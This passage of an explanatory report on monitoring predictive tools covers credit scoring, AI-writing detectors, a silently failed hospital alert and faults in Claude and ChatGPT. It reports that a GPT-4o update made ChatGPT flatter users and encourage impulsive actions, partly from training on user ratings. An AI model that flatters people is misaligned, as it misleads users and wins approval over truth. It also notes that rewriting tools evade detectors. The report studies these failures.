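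Courts can also end cash bail without a score. In 2019 Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, stopped requiring it for most misdemeanours. Most people arrested for these offences now go home promptly, without a hearing. People accused of family violence or repeated drink-driving, among others, see a judge, with a lawyer. Six years later, the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety* reported that public safety had improved. Other changes in those years may explain part of the improvement, but the county achieved it with a list of charges that require a hearing, which staff can apply without making a forecast.

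## Credit scores

Lenders learn more about the accuracy of their forecasts than judges do. They record whether borrowers make each monthly payment, and every default costs somebody money. A lender still doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid (the selective labels problem), but few hospitals, courts or police forces have records as prompt and complete. Banks use these records to monitor their forecasts routinely, and American regulators have written rules for this monitoring. It still failed before the 2008 financial crisis, when default models badly underestimated losses on mortgages that lenders had sold to investors. It also didn't stop Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, from relying on one generation of credit score for more than twenty years.

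### How a credit score is built

A developer takes a large sample of credit files from a past date and finds out who fell behind on a debt in the next two years. The files list each person's loans and cards, how much they owe, how long they have had each account and whether they paid on time. The developer then fits a formula, usually a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these facts into a probability of falling behind.

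The last step is to convert the probability into points. Suppose that at 660 points, 15 people repay for each one who defaults, and that every additional 20 points doubles those odds. The chance of default is then 1 in 16 (6.3%) at 660, 1 in 31 (3.2%) at 680 and 1 in 61 (1.6%) at 700.

The best-known American score comes from the Fair Isaac Corporation, or FICO. Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, calculate it from their own files and sell it to lenders. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, explain that the score ranks people by their chance of a negative credit event, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, within two years. It leaves out income and assets, so losing a job does not in itself change it. Mortgage lenders therefore combine it with other facts, such as the applicant's debts relative to income and the size of the loan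 relative to the value of the home.

Mortgages also last much longer than two years. Rajan and colleagues cite 1993 research that found FICO scores were about 25% worse at predicting mortgage defaults over three to five years.

The chance of default at a given score also changes over time. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) covers millions of American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. About 12% of the 2007 loans defaulted within two years, compared with 1.4% of the home-purchase loans made in 2015, although borrowers' average FICO score had risen only moderately. In the invented example, if everyone's odds of repayment halved, a person with 680 points would be as risky as a person with 660 used to be.

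### Defaults by score band, challengers and the stability index

Lenders first compare forecast defaults with actual defaults in each band of scores. Suppose a bank made 10,000 loans two years ago.

| Score band | Loans | Forecast defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 300 (15%) |
| Middle | 6,000 | 240 (4%) | 330 (5.5%) |
| High | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 30 (1.5%) |
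| Total | 10,000 | 460 | 660 |

Kiefer and Mayock measure the gap as 100 × (expected − actual) / actual, which here is −30%. The score still ranked the three bands correctly, so only its calibration was wrong. Calibration matters because banks use the forecasts to set interest rates and decide how much money to hold against losses. A bank can often correct such a gap by recalibrating the model without changing its weights, as researchers recommended for the heart disease equations.

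Many lenders also keep a challenger model, a rival to the one in use. At first the challenger usually scores the same applicants without affecting decisions. Suppose each model would approve 6,500 of 10,000 applicants, and 6,000 of those are approved by both. The lender has lent to the 500 people whom only the current model approves, so it can count their defaults. To learn about the 500 whom only the challenger approves, it has to lend to some of them, for instance by letting the challenger decide a random 5% of applications. The lender may lose money on those loans, but it can estimate the loss beforehand and cap it. A court that tested a bail score this way would be experimenting with people's liberty and safety.

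Both comparisons need outcomes, which take up to two years to arrive. The population stability index needs only the scores, so a lender can calculate it every month. It compares the share of applicants in each band with the share the lender expected, usually the share in the data used to build the model:

index = sum over bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

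Suppose the lender expected 20% of applicants to fall in the low band, 60% in the middle and 20% in the high band, but the actual shares are 35%, 50% and 15%.

| Band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.182 | 0.018 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |

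The products add up to about 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 warrants a closer look, and a higher value means a major shift. These cut-offs are conventions with no deeper justification.

The index measures how much the mix of applicants has changed, not how accurate the model is. If the people in each band go on defaulting at 10%, 4% and 1%, the model is as accurate as ever, even though the index is 0.12. The bank should still expect more defaults, because more of its applicants are in the low band. If the shares stay at 20%, 60% and 20% while the default rate doubles in every band, the index is zero even though the forecasts are badly wrong.

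### Regulation B and the guidance on model risk

The older of the two American rules is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Under it, a lender may score applicants on their age only if its system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and even then it may not mark down people aged 62 or over for their age. To qualify, the lender must periodically revalidate the system and adjust it as needed to keep it predictive, though the regulation sets no interval. A lender that buys a system must test it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them, and if the system fails, it no longer qualifies for that lender. This comes close to a sunset mechanism, but a lender whose system fails may no longer score age and may keep using the rest of the system.

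In April 2011, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued broader guidance covering the risks of every kind of model a bank uses. It is known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) summarises its three core elements of validation as a check of the reasoning and data behind the model, ongoing monitoring, and a comparison of the model's forecasts with outcomes. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers challenge them. The Dutch probation service had none of these arrangements when its software was producing wrong scores.

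On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps the main ideas, including independent challenge and the comparison of forecasts with outcomes, but leaves the timing to each bank. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative AI. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. On the same day the OCC withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

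When a model no longer performs as expected, the agencies suggest manually correcting its output, adjusting the model or redeveloping it. They do not mention withdrawing it. It is too early to know whether banks will monitor their models less under the looser guidance.

Neither version was aimed at nonbank lenders, and Kiefer and Mayock report that such lenders made half of all first mortgages in 2015, up from 30% in 2007. Examiners also looked less closely at scores that banks bought than at scores they built themselves. Bhide (2017) describes an FDIC guide that told examiners they needed no further information about the scoring system when a lender used a generic score, which a vendor builds from credit bureau files for all lenders. A bank that builds its own model, perhaps with income as an input, has more to explain, and may also face questions about whether the model disadvantages a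 protected group. The lighter scrutiny gave banks a reason other than accuracy to prefer FICO scores.

### Why default models failed before 2008

The routine depends on the lender caring about defaults, and before 2008 many American lenders did not have to. They sold their subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) to investors, who received the repayments and bore the losses. The share of new subprime loans sold to investors grew from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors could typically return a loan only if the borrower defaulted within three months, so later defaults cost the original lender nothing.

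Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, the published version of their 2009 draft, argue that selling loans to investors made the models wrong. Suppose two applicants have the same FICO score and the same deposit, and a loan officer hears that one of them works for a firm that is about to close. A bank that keeps its loans will charge that applicant more or refuse. A bank that sells its loans has no reason to ask about the employer, because the investor sees only the score and the size of the loan relative to the home, and pays the same for both loans. The borrowers with a given score then become riskier, although the recorded data have not changed.

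Rajan and colleagues found that FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, as lenders came to rely much less on other information. They fitted a default model to loans made between 1997 and 2000 and used it to forecast defaults within two years on later loans. The model forecast that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did.

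Falling house prices cannot explain that result, because the national index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. But they do explain much of what happened to the loans made in 2005 and 2006. Rajan and colleagues tested this by refitting the model every year, and then by adding the actual change in house prices over the following two years, which no lender could have known.

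| Loans made in | Shortfall, model fitted to 1997–2000 | Shortfall, model refitted every year | Shortfall, refitted and given future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

Even the best-informed model forecast a default rate about 5 or 6 percentage points below the actual rate. The method itself was not at fault. The team also used it to forecast defaults on 1999 and 2000 loans to borrowers who had documented little of their finances, based on loans made in the years just before, and the average error was close to zero. From 2003 the errors were larger for these borrowers than for those who had documented their income and assets. This is the expected result if the explanation is right, because loan officers' own enquiries matter most where there are few documents.

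Economists call this kind of failure the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that a statistical relationship measured under one set of incentives may not hold under another. The failure was hard for a monitoring team to see because the average FICO score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 to 636 between 1997 and 2006, which a stability index would have registered as a shift towards apparently safer customers. Defaults revealed the problem, but two full years of data on the 2004 loans were available only in 2006, when lenders were making the worst loans of all. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's, whose model investors used to value these loans, raised its forecast of defaults on loans without documents by about 60%.

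Kiefer and Mayock doubt that the sale of loans is the main explanation. They fitted a separate model to each year's mortgages from 2004 to 2016 and tested each model on loans from all the other years. The forecasts were often far off, including for loans made after 2008, when private investors had almost stopped buying mortgages. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, also failed. They attribute the errors to the changing economy, because the facts on an application form relate differently to later job losses and house prices in a boom than in a slump. Fitting the model to a mixture of good and bad years made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest.

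The two accounts are compatible. Changes in the economy can make any default model inaccurate, but they do not easily explain why the errors before 2008 were larger for borrowers who provided few documents, since these borrowers mostly lived in the same areas as other borrowers. Under either account, a bank that refits its model to recent loans will have a model suited to the conditions of two years earlier.

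### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Classic FICO

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors in those mortgages against default. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates and controls both companies. For decades, lenders selling them a loan had to supply the borrower's credit scores, if any existed, from a group of old FICO versions known as Classic FICO. FICO released several newer versions, but the mortgage market kept using the old ones.

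In 2018 Congress required the FHFA and the two companies to set standards for validating and choosing credit scores. The agency approved two newer scores in October 2022, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Both use trended data, which track a borrower's balances over time, and both count rent payments where a credit file includes them. The ABA Banking Journal reported that under the 2022 plan, lenders would deliver both scores with every loan and buy reports from two credit bureaus instead of three. According to HousingWire, the start date moved from early 2024 to late 2025 after the industry and members of Congress objected.

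On 8 July 2025 the agency's new director, Bill Pulte, replaced that plan with a rule that let lenders use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 but still required three reports. He made the change "effective immediately", but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not change their policies to accept VantageScore until April 2026. A pilot limited to 50 lenders began on 1 May, and on 4 September Pulte opened VantageScore to all lenders (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). That month, 37% of the conventional mortgage applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore.

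FICO 10T will take longer. On 24 November 2026 the agency scheduled a pilot for December 2027, a limited rollout for April 2028 and general use for September 2028, when it plans to retire Classic FICO (Baynes (2026), in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). If the agency meets these targets, the retirement will come ten years after the law and almost six years after the approval of the replacements.

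### The cost of switching

Lenders, mortgage insurers and investors have built Classic FICO into their systems. Before Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can accept FICO 10T, lenders and the two companies have to update underwriting software, loan delivery platforms, price lists and the capital rules for mortgage insurers. Investors also need years of past scores to estimate how loans with a given score perform. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not publish historical FICO 10T scores until July 2026, after FICO had agreed to release them in December 2025.

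Changes of plan added to the cost. Dodd Frank Update, a trade publication, reported that many firms had been planning to update their systems for two credit reports when Pulte kept three. The number of reports affects the score, because lenders normally use the middle of three scores but generally expected to use the lower of two. A borrower with scores of 700, 680 and 650 has a score of 680 with three reports, but would have 650 with two if the lender bought the reports with the 700 and 650 scores.

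Credit score thresholds, like the 7.5% threshold for statins, are specific to one tool. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge a fee that depends partly on the borrower's score, and the same person can get very different scores from FICO and VantageScore. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described borrowers with, for example, a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708 (Once (2026), in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). If the higher score lowers the fee by half a percentage point, the borrower saves $1,500 on a $300,000 loan. Other borrowers lose, and a loan originator told the same magazine that people with long credit histories, like her, tend to score lower on VantageScore.

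Letting lenders choose which score to submit creates a problem that the 2022 plan would have avoided. Suppose a borrower's risk corresponds to 680 points. Two equally good scores are each 20 points too high or 20 points too low, independently and with equal chance, so each is right on average. But a lender that checks both and submits the higher one will submit 700 three times out of four and 660 once, an average of 690. Unless the fee schedule allows for this, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will charge too little for the risk. Lenders have a reason to submit the higher score, because they sell the loans and the borrower wants the lower fee. The agency requires one model for all the borrowers on a loan, but this does not prevent a lender from choosing the more favorable model for each loan. The agency has promised to assess the risks and reduce them where appropriate.

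### FICO against VantageScore

The three credit bureaus own VantageScore, and they sell the files and scores that FICO's mortgage business depends on. Pulte presents the change as an attack on a monopoly and says that FICO has raised its price per score by 1,800% since 2020. But as American Banker's *Fannie, Freddie add VantageScore, keep tri-merge* pointed out, the July 2025 decision strengthened the bureaus. FICO's shares fell about 20% on the day he opened VantageScore to everyone. The bureaus' shares fell too, because he also said he was seriously considering requiring only two reports.

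FICO describes 10T as the most predictive credit score on the market, and VantageScore's chief executive, Silvio Tavares, calls his company's score "more modern and predictive". VantageScore's supporters say it can score about 33 million more adults than FICO's models. These include an estimated 24 million people with dormant credit files, of whom about 77% rank as near prime or prime, the safer grades of borrower. But that ranking is based on VantageScore's own scores, so it does not show that these people would repay a mortgage.

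Outsiders can now test part of the dispute with published data on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac acquired between April 2013 and September 2025, which include scores from both new models. Researchers can compare how well each model ranked the borrowers. But lenders approved those borrowers under rules built around Classic FICO, so the data provide little evidence about people whom only VantageScore can score, or about how lenders behave when they can choose between scores. Deep Future Analytics estimated that the change would save the market more than $930 million in its first year, but this does not settle the question of accuracy, because lower fees save borrowers money whether or not their loans are safer.

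Evidence on lending under the new rules will come from the loans made under them. Loans made in September 2026, when all lenders could first use VantageScore, will be two years old in September 2028, when the agency plans to retire Classic FICO.

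## AI systems that fail without visible errors

A lender that waits two years learns which borrowers defaulted, but a university that runs an essay through an AI-writing detector may never learn who wrote it, and so cannot tell whether the score was right. Hospitals and AI companies can usually check their systems against a correct answer, though a fault can continue until someone does so. OpenAI found a fault in ChatGPT within three days, while a Boston hospital took more than three years to notice that a drug-safety alert had stopped working properly.

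### How AI-writing detectors score text

Many early detectors measure perplexity, which is roughly how badly a language model predicts each word of a text. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat predictable prose as a sign of AI. Newer products such as Pangram are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing to tell the two apart.

Many universities already used Turnitin's plagiarism software when the company added an AI detector to it in 2023. *University removes AI detection feature from Turnitin*, an article in the American student newspaper The Hawk, explains that the detector splits a paper into overlapping segments of about five to ten sentences. It gives each sentence a score between 0 (human) and 1 (AI), and the teacher sees a percentage for the whole paper.

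A teacher can check a plagiarism report by opening the source it names and comparing the two texts. An AI detector cannot provide such evidence, as Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. Accused students can show drafts or an editing history, if they kept them, which makes it more plausible that they wrote the essay but doesn't explain the detector's score.

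Turnitin claims a false positive rate below 1% for its AI detector. If the rate were exactly 1% per essay and the errors were independent, a student who wrote 30 essays without AI during a degree would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag. The errors are probably not independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing once is likely to do so again. Fewer students would then get a false flag, but some of them would get several.

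### False flags on human writing

The best-known evidence against AI-text detectors comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on essays that Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English language test. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, reports that the detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

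Liang and colleagues traced the errors to perplexity, since people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words. When they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them as AI-written. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin replied that its own detector treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

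Detectors have improved since then. Researchers now test them on writing that predates ChatGPT and is therefore almost certainly human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used essays from applicants to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2022. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used published abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used abstracts from a single journal. All three tested commercial products. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native writers.

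| Human writing | Detector | Wrongly flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays, 2020–22 | GPTZero | 0.8% of applicants |
| Admissions essays, 2020–22 | Pangram | 0.3% of applicants |
| 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | GPTZero and Pangram | none |
| 5,000 abstracts, 2009–18 | Pangram | 1 abstract (0.02%) |
| Manuscripts by non-native writers, 2018–22 | 13 public detectors | 0% to 100%, depending on the detector |

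The admissions essays are the most useful test for universities because they were private, so developers are unlikely to have trained their detectors on them. Isley and colleagues counted an applicant as flagged if the detector flagged any of about five essays. They found no higher error rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. Even with no errors in 306 abstracts, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%.

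The low false-flag rates also depend on which labels the university counts as flags. GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" as a flag, the share of pre-ChatGPT applicants wrongly flagged rose to between about 3% and 12%, depending on the detector, the year and the confidence required.

The public detectors were far less consistent. Park and colleagues compared each manuscript with a professionally edited version, so the author and the content stayed the same. After editing, one detector's false positive rate rose from 19.9% to 27.3%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, but that connection cannot explain such a large disagreement between detectors.

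None of these studies tested Turnitin's detector. A university that uses it is relying on the company's claims about its accuracy, and the good results for GPTZero and Pangram don't apply to Turnitin's detector.

### Edited text and new models

Commercial detectors do much worse when a person writes a text and then uses AI to improve it. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish the prose of the human abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished older abstracts and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Whether these flags are errors depends on the university's rules, because AI did alter the wording. But the university cannot tell from the score whether a student asked for help with English or for a whole essay.

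Students who cheat can evade detectors by running AI-written text through a program that rewrites it. After Karr and colleagues did this to their AI-written texts with one such program, Undetectable AI, the two detectors flagged at most 4% of them. Honest students who only polish their work are therefore more likely to face an accusation than dishonest ones who use such a program.

Results also depend on which AI detector is used. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on human-written peer reviews that AI had polished. Pangram labelled 74.7% of them human, and GPTZero labelled 10.5% human. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the two detectors disagreed on 118 of 1,000 news articles, and Pangram labelled 108 of those 118 as AI.

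Detectors of AI-written text can also stop working suddenly when a new model is released. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite the same scientific abstracts. They trained detectors on each company's older models and tested them on that company's next model, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. A university's detector could therefore work through several releases and then miss almost all the text written by the next model.

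Pangram missed 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 79.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. The company retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, so these figures describe an old product.

Retraining does not fully solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, since each detector added its own false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

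Nakajima and Mizuno report that in 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used the AI-text detector Pangram to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the total.

### Universities that switched detectors off and those that kept them

OpenAI released its own detector of AI-written text on 31 January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July, less than six months later, citing a "low rate of accuracy" in a note added to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). At launch, the company had said that the tool caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, if AI had written 200 of 1,000 essays, the tool would have flagged 52 of them along with 72 human essays, so most of its flags would have been wrong.

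Australian Catholic University (ACU) warned staff about false positives from Turnitin's AI detector in May 2023 (*Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, 2023). A year later, it told them that they needed evidence besides the detector's score to refer a student for misconduct (ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*). It switched the detector off on 17 March 2025, nearly 22 months after the first warning, and described the change as a pilot (*Turnitin AI indicator tool*, 2025).

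In 2024 the university recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents described in Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). A deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said that the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. That share does not measure the detector's error rate, because some students whose cases the university upheld may have been innocent but unable to prove it, and some of those it cleared may have used AI.

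RNZ (2025) reported that one of the accused, a final-year nursing student called Madeleine, was applying for graduate jobs when she received the accusation. Her investigation took six months, during which her transcript showed "results withheld".

The University of Melbourne still uses Turnitin's detector. The university argues in *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* that critics often cite poor free tools unrelated to Turnitin, and wrongly assume that a high score leads automatically to an allegation. The 2026 studies support the first point, since the public detectors did far worse than the commercial ones. Whether the second point holds depends on what happens in hearings. The student union, UMSU, describes a hearing of about five minutes in which the only question was why the student's writing might have come up as AI-generated. The panel remarked that the technology was unreliable,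 and the university dropped the allegation a week later.

Turnitin tells universities that an AI-detection score may be wrong and should not be the "sole basis" for action against a student. Universities must then find other evidence, which is difficult when the score is what raised the suspicion. *Over a dozen unis are using AI to catch AI* (Bergin, 2025) reported that at least a dozen Australian universities were using detectors. Turnitin's software was still scanning Australian coursework in 2026. Open Forum's *Short cuts* (2026) cites Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI, but that figure comes from the same detector.

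Without a detector, staff rely on their own judgement. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to read up to 100 essays each and rate how likely it was that AI had written them. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.70, and one officer gave almost every essay the same rating. The researchers treated GPTZero's labels as correct, so the comparison favours the software. Still, the study gives no reason to think that a teacher's judgement is safer for students than a good commercial detector. Oral exams and supervised writing avoid the need to guess, but they take more staff time.

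### A Boston alert that stopped firing

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often damages the thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore programmed its record system to remind doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. The reminder follows a fixed rule, but it can fail silently in the same way as a predictive tool.

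In November 2009 the hospital changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the reminder rule. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) explains why the effect was hard to see. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but they were not due a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as old patients stopped the drug and new ones started it.

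In February 2013, Adam Wright chose this reminder to demonstrate the system for a study, and it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day, 39 months after the code had changed. Wright and colleagues estimate that the system should have produced 33,293 reminders in that time but produced 23,519, so 9,774 were missing. Fewer patients than that were affected, because one patient can trigger many reminders.

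The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired and found a worse case. Somebody had accidentally added two conditions to a reminder about lead tests for two-year-olds, which stopped it from appearing for 850 days. It should have fired an estimated 176,708 times in that period. The reminders resumed after somebody removed the conditions. Neither change was recorded, and the team had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

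Users were much quicker to notice faults that produced extra alerts. After a software upgrade, the system prompted doctors to order mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy, and users complained immediately. Michigan's nurses had also reacted within weeks to a surge in sepsis alerts, but users seldom report an alert that fails to appear.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed senior doctors in charge of hospital information systems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced a malfunction. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the 29 sites, while reviews of alert performance had revealed them at only 6. The sample was small and not representative, but a later paper, *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022), described nine similar cases from several organisations, including some in which alerts failed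 to appear.

### Faults in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that affected its chatbot Claude in August and September 2025. In one of them, the company's software began on 5 August to send some short requests to servers meant for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, at first. A routine change on 29 August made the problem much worse, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. Because the system tended to keep sending the same user to the same server, some people got many bad answers while others got none.

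The other two faults began in late August. A configuration error occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most likely next word, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added for a related problem in December 2024 hid this fault until they removed it, thinking they had fixed the cause. One error had also masked another in the Dutch probation service's OxRec.

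Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, tried the changes by hand and released them to a small group first. It admits that its tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late August. It deployed the fixes on its own platforms between 2 and 16 September.

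In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes combined to cause this. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often rate agreeable answers highly.

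OpenAI's automated tests of a new version of GPT‑4o looked good, but none of them measured flattery. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI still began releasing it on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the staff monitoring its use could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began to restore the old version. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

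| | Boston reminder | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What broke | Rule did not recognise a new drug code | Requests went to the wrong servers, and two faults affected word choice | Update made answers flattering |
| What missed it | Doctors' reports | Benchmarks, spot checks, release to a small group | Automated tests, A/B test |
| Who noticed | A researcher, by chance | Users | Staff monitoring use and feedback |
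| Time until the organisation knew | 39 months | About three weeks until it investigated | Three days |

The accounts of the Claude and ChatGPT failures come from the companies themselves, and outsiders could check little of them. But it makes sense that the less visible failures took longer to find. Users could read ChatGPT's flattering answers on the screen. Claude's faults were also visible, but only some of the time and mixed with ordinary mistakes, while the missing reminders left no visible sign.

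### Checks that reveal silent failure

Made-up test cases could have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas. Testers need to run such cases through the live system regularly, because a later change can break a rule that used to work. For the Boston reminder, the case could be an invented patient who has taken amiodarone for two years without a thyroid test. If no reminder appears, something is broken. Wright's demonstration was an accidental version of this check. But a test patient created before November 2009 would have kept the old code and passed every time, so testers have to create new cases as well as rerun old ones. The method also finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and none of OpenAI's many tests covered flattery.

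Fixed tests are less likely to detect faults when a system's answers vary. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions right, and a fault lowers this to 40% on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the average score falls by about 0.3 points. Chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. If it affects 16%, the score falls by 6.4 points, and the fault is obvious. Anthropic has developed more sensitive tests and says it will run tests continuously on the systems its users rely on.

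Engineers can also run the same inputs through a second, trusted version of the calculation and compare the results. Anthropic's engineers found that the faulty shortcut gave correct answers on ordinary processors. This helped them locate the problem, and they replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. The Dutch inspectorate found OxRec's errors by a similar comparison. This method cannot detect a mistake in the formula itself, because both versions would contain it. For a chatbot, small differences between types of hardware are normal, so engineers must decide how large a difference counts as a fault.

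A hospital can also compare how often each alert fires with how often it expects the alert to fire. Like the stability index that lenders use, this check requires no data on outcomes. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined the firing rates of 226 alerts in Oregon, both by eye and with statistical limits on normal variation. This check would have caught the Boston lead reminder as soon as it stopped firing. The slow decline in the amiodarone reminders would have been harder to spot, and a hospital cannot use firing rates to detect an alert that fires at the usual rate for the wrong patients.

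Nakajima and Mizuno propose a similar early warning for AI-writing detectors. They found that the more two models differed in vocabulary, the less well a detector trained on one caught the other's text (rank correlation −0.85). The two models whose text evaded the detectors, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. A university or vendor could measure this difference as soon as a new model came out. But the pattern comes from models already released, and nobody has yet shown that it predicts the next failure.

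Before anybody acts on a model's scores, an institution can test it silently by running it on real cases without showing staff the output, as hospitals did with the newer version of Epic's sepsis model. A silent test cannot show how staff respond to an alert or whether they start to ignore it. It also does little to detect faults that appear later. The Boston reminder, for example, would have passed a silent test run before November 2009.

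Another check is to take a random sample of cases, including those the system did not flag, and find out what happened. A hospital could look up 100 patients who have taken amiodarone for over a year and count those without a recent thyroid test. Small samples can miss rare faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of conversations, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 45% chance of not seeing it. Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome, as when a warning leads nurses to save a patient. Universities usually can't check AI-writing detectors this way because they don't know who wrote the sampled essays. They can only use essays of known origin, such as those written before ChatGPT or under supervision.

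A randomised trial like Dane County's is needed to find out whether a working tool does any good, since none of these checks can show that. OpenAI's A/B test was also randomised, but it missed the fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery makes people like them more. Such a test can detect harm only if it measures an outcome that the harm would change and runs long enough for the harm to appear.

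## Why the tools stay in use

Test cases, firing rates and silent trials can show that a tool is weak, but institutions have often kept weak tools for years after somebody showed the problem. Several explanations are plausible, and each fits some tools well and others badly.

### Failures that nobody sees

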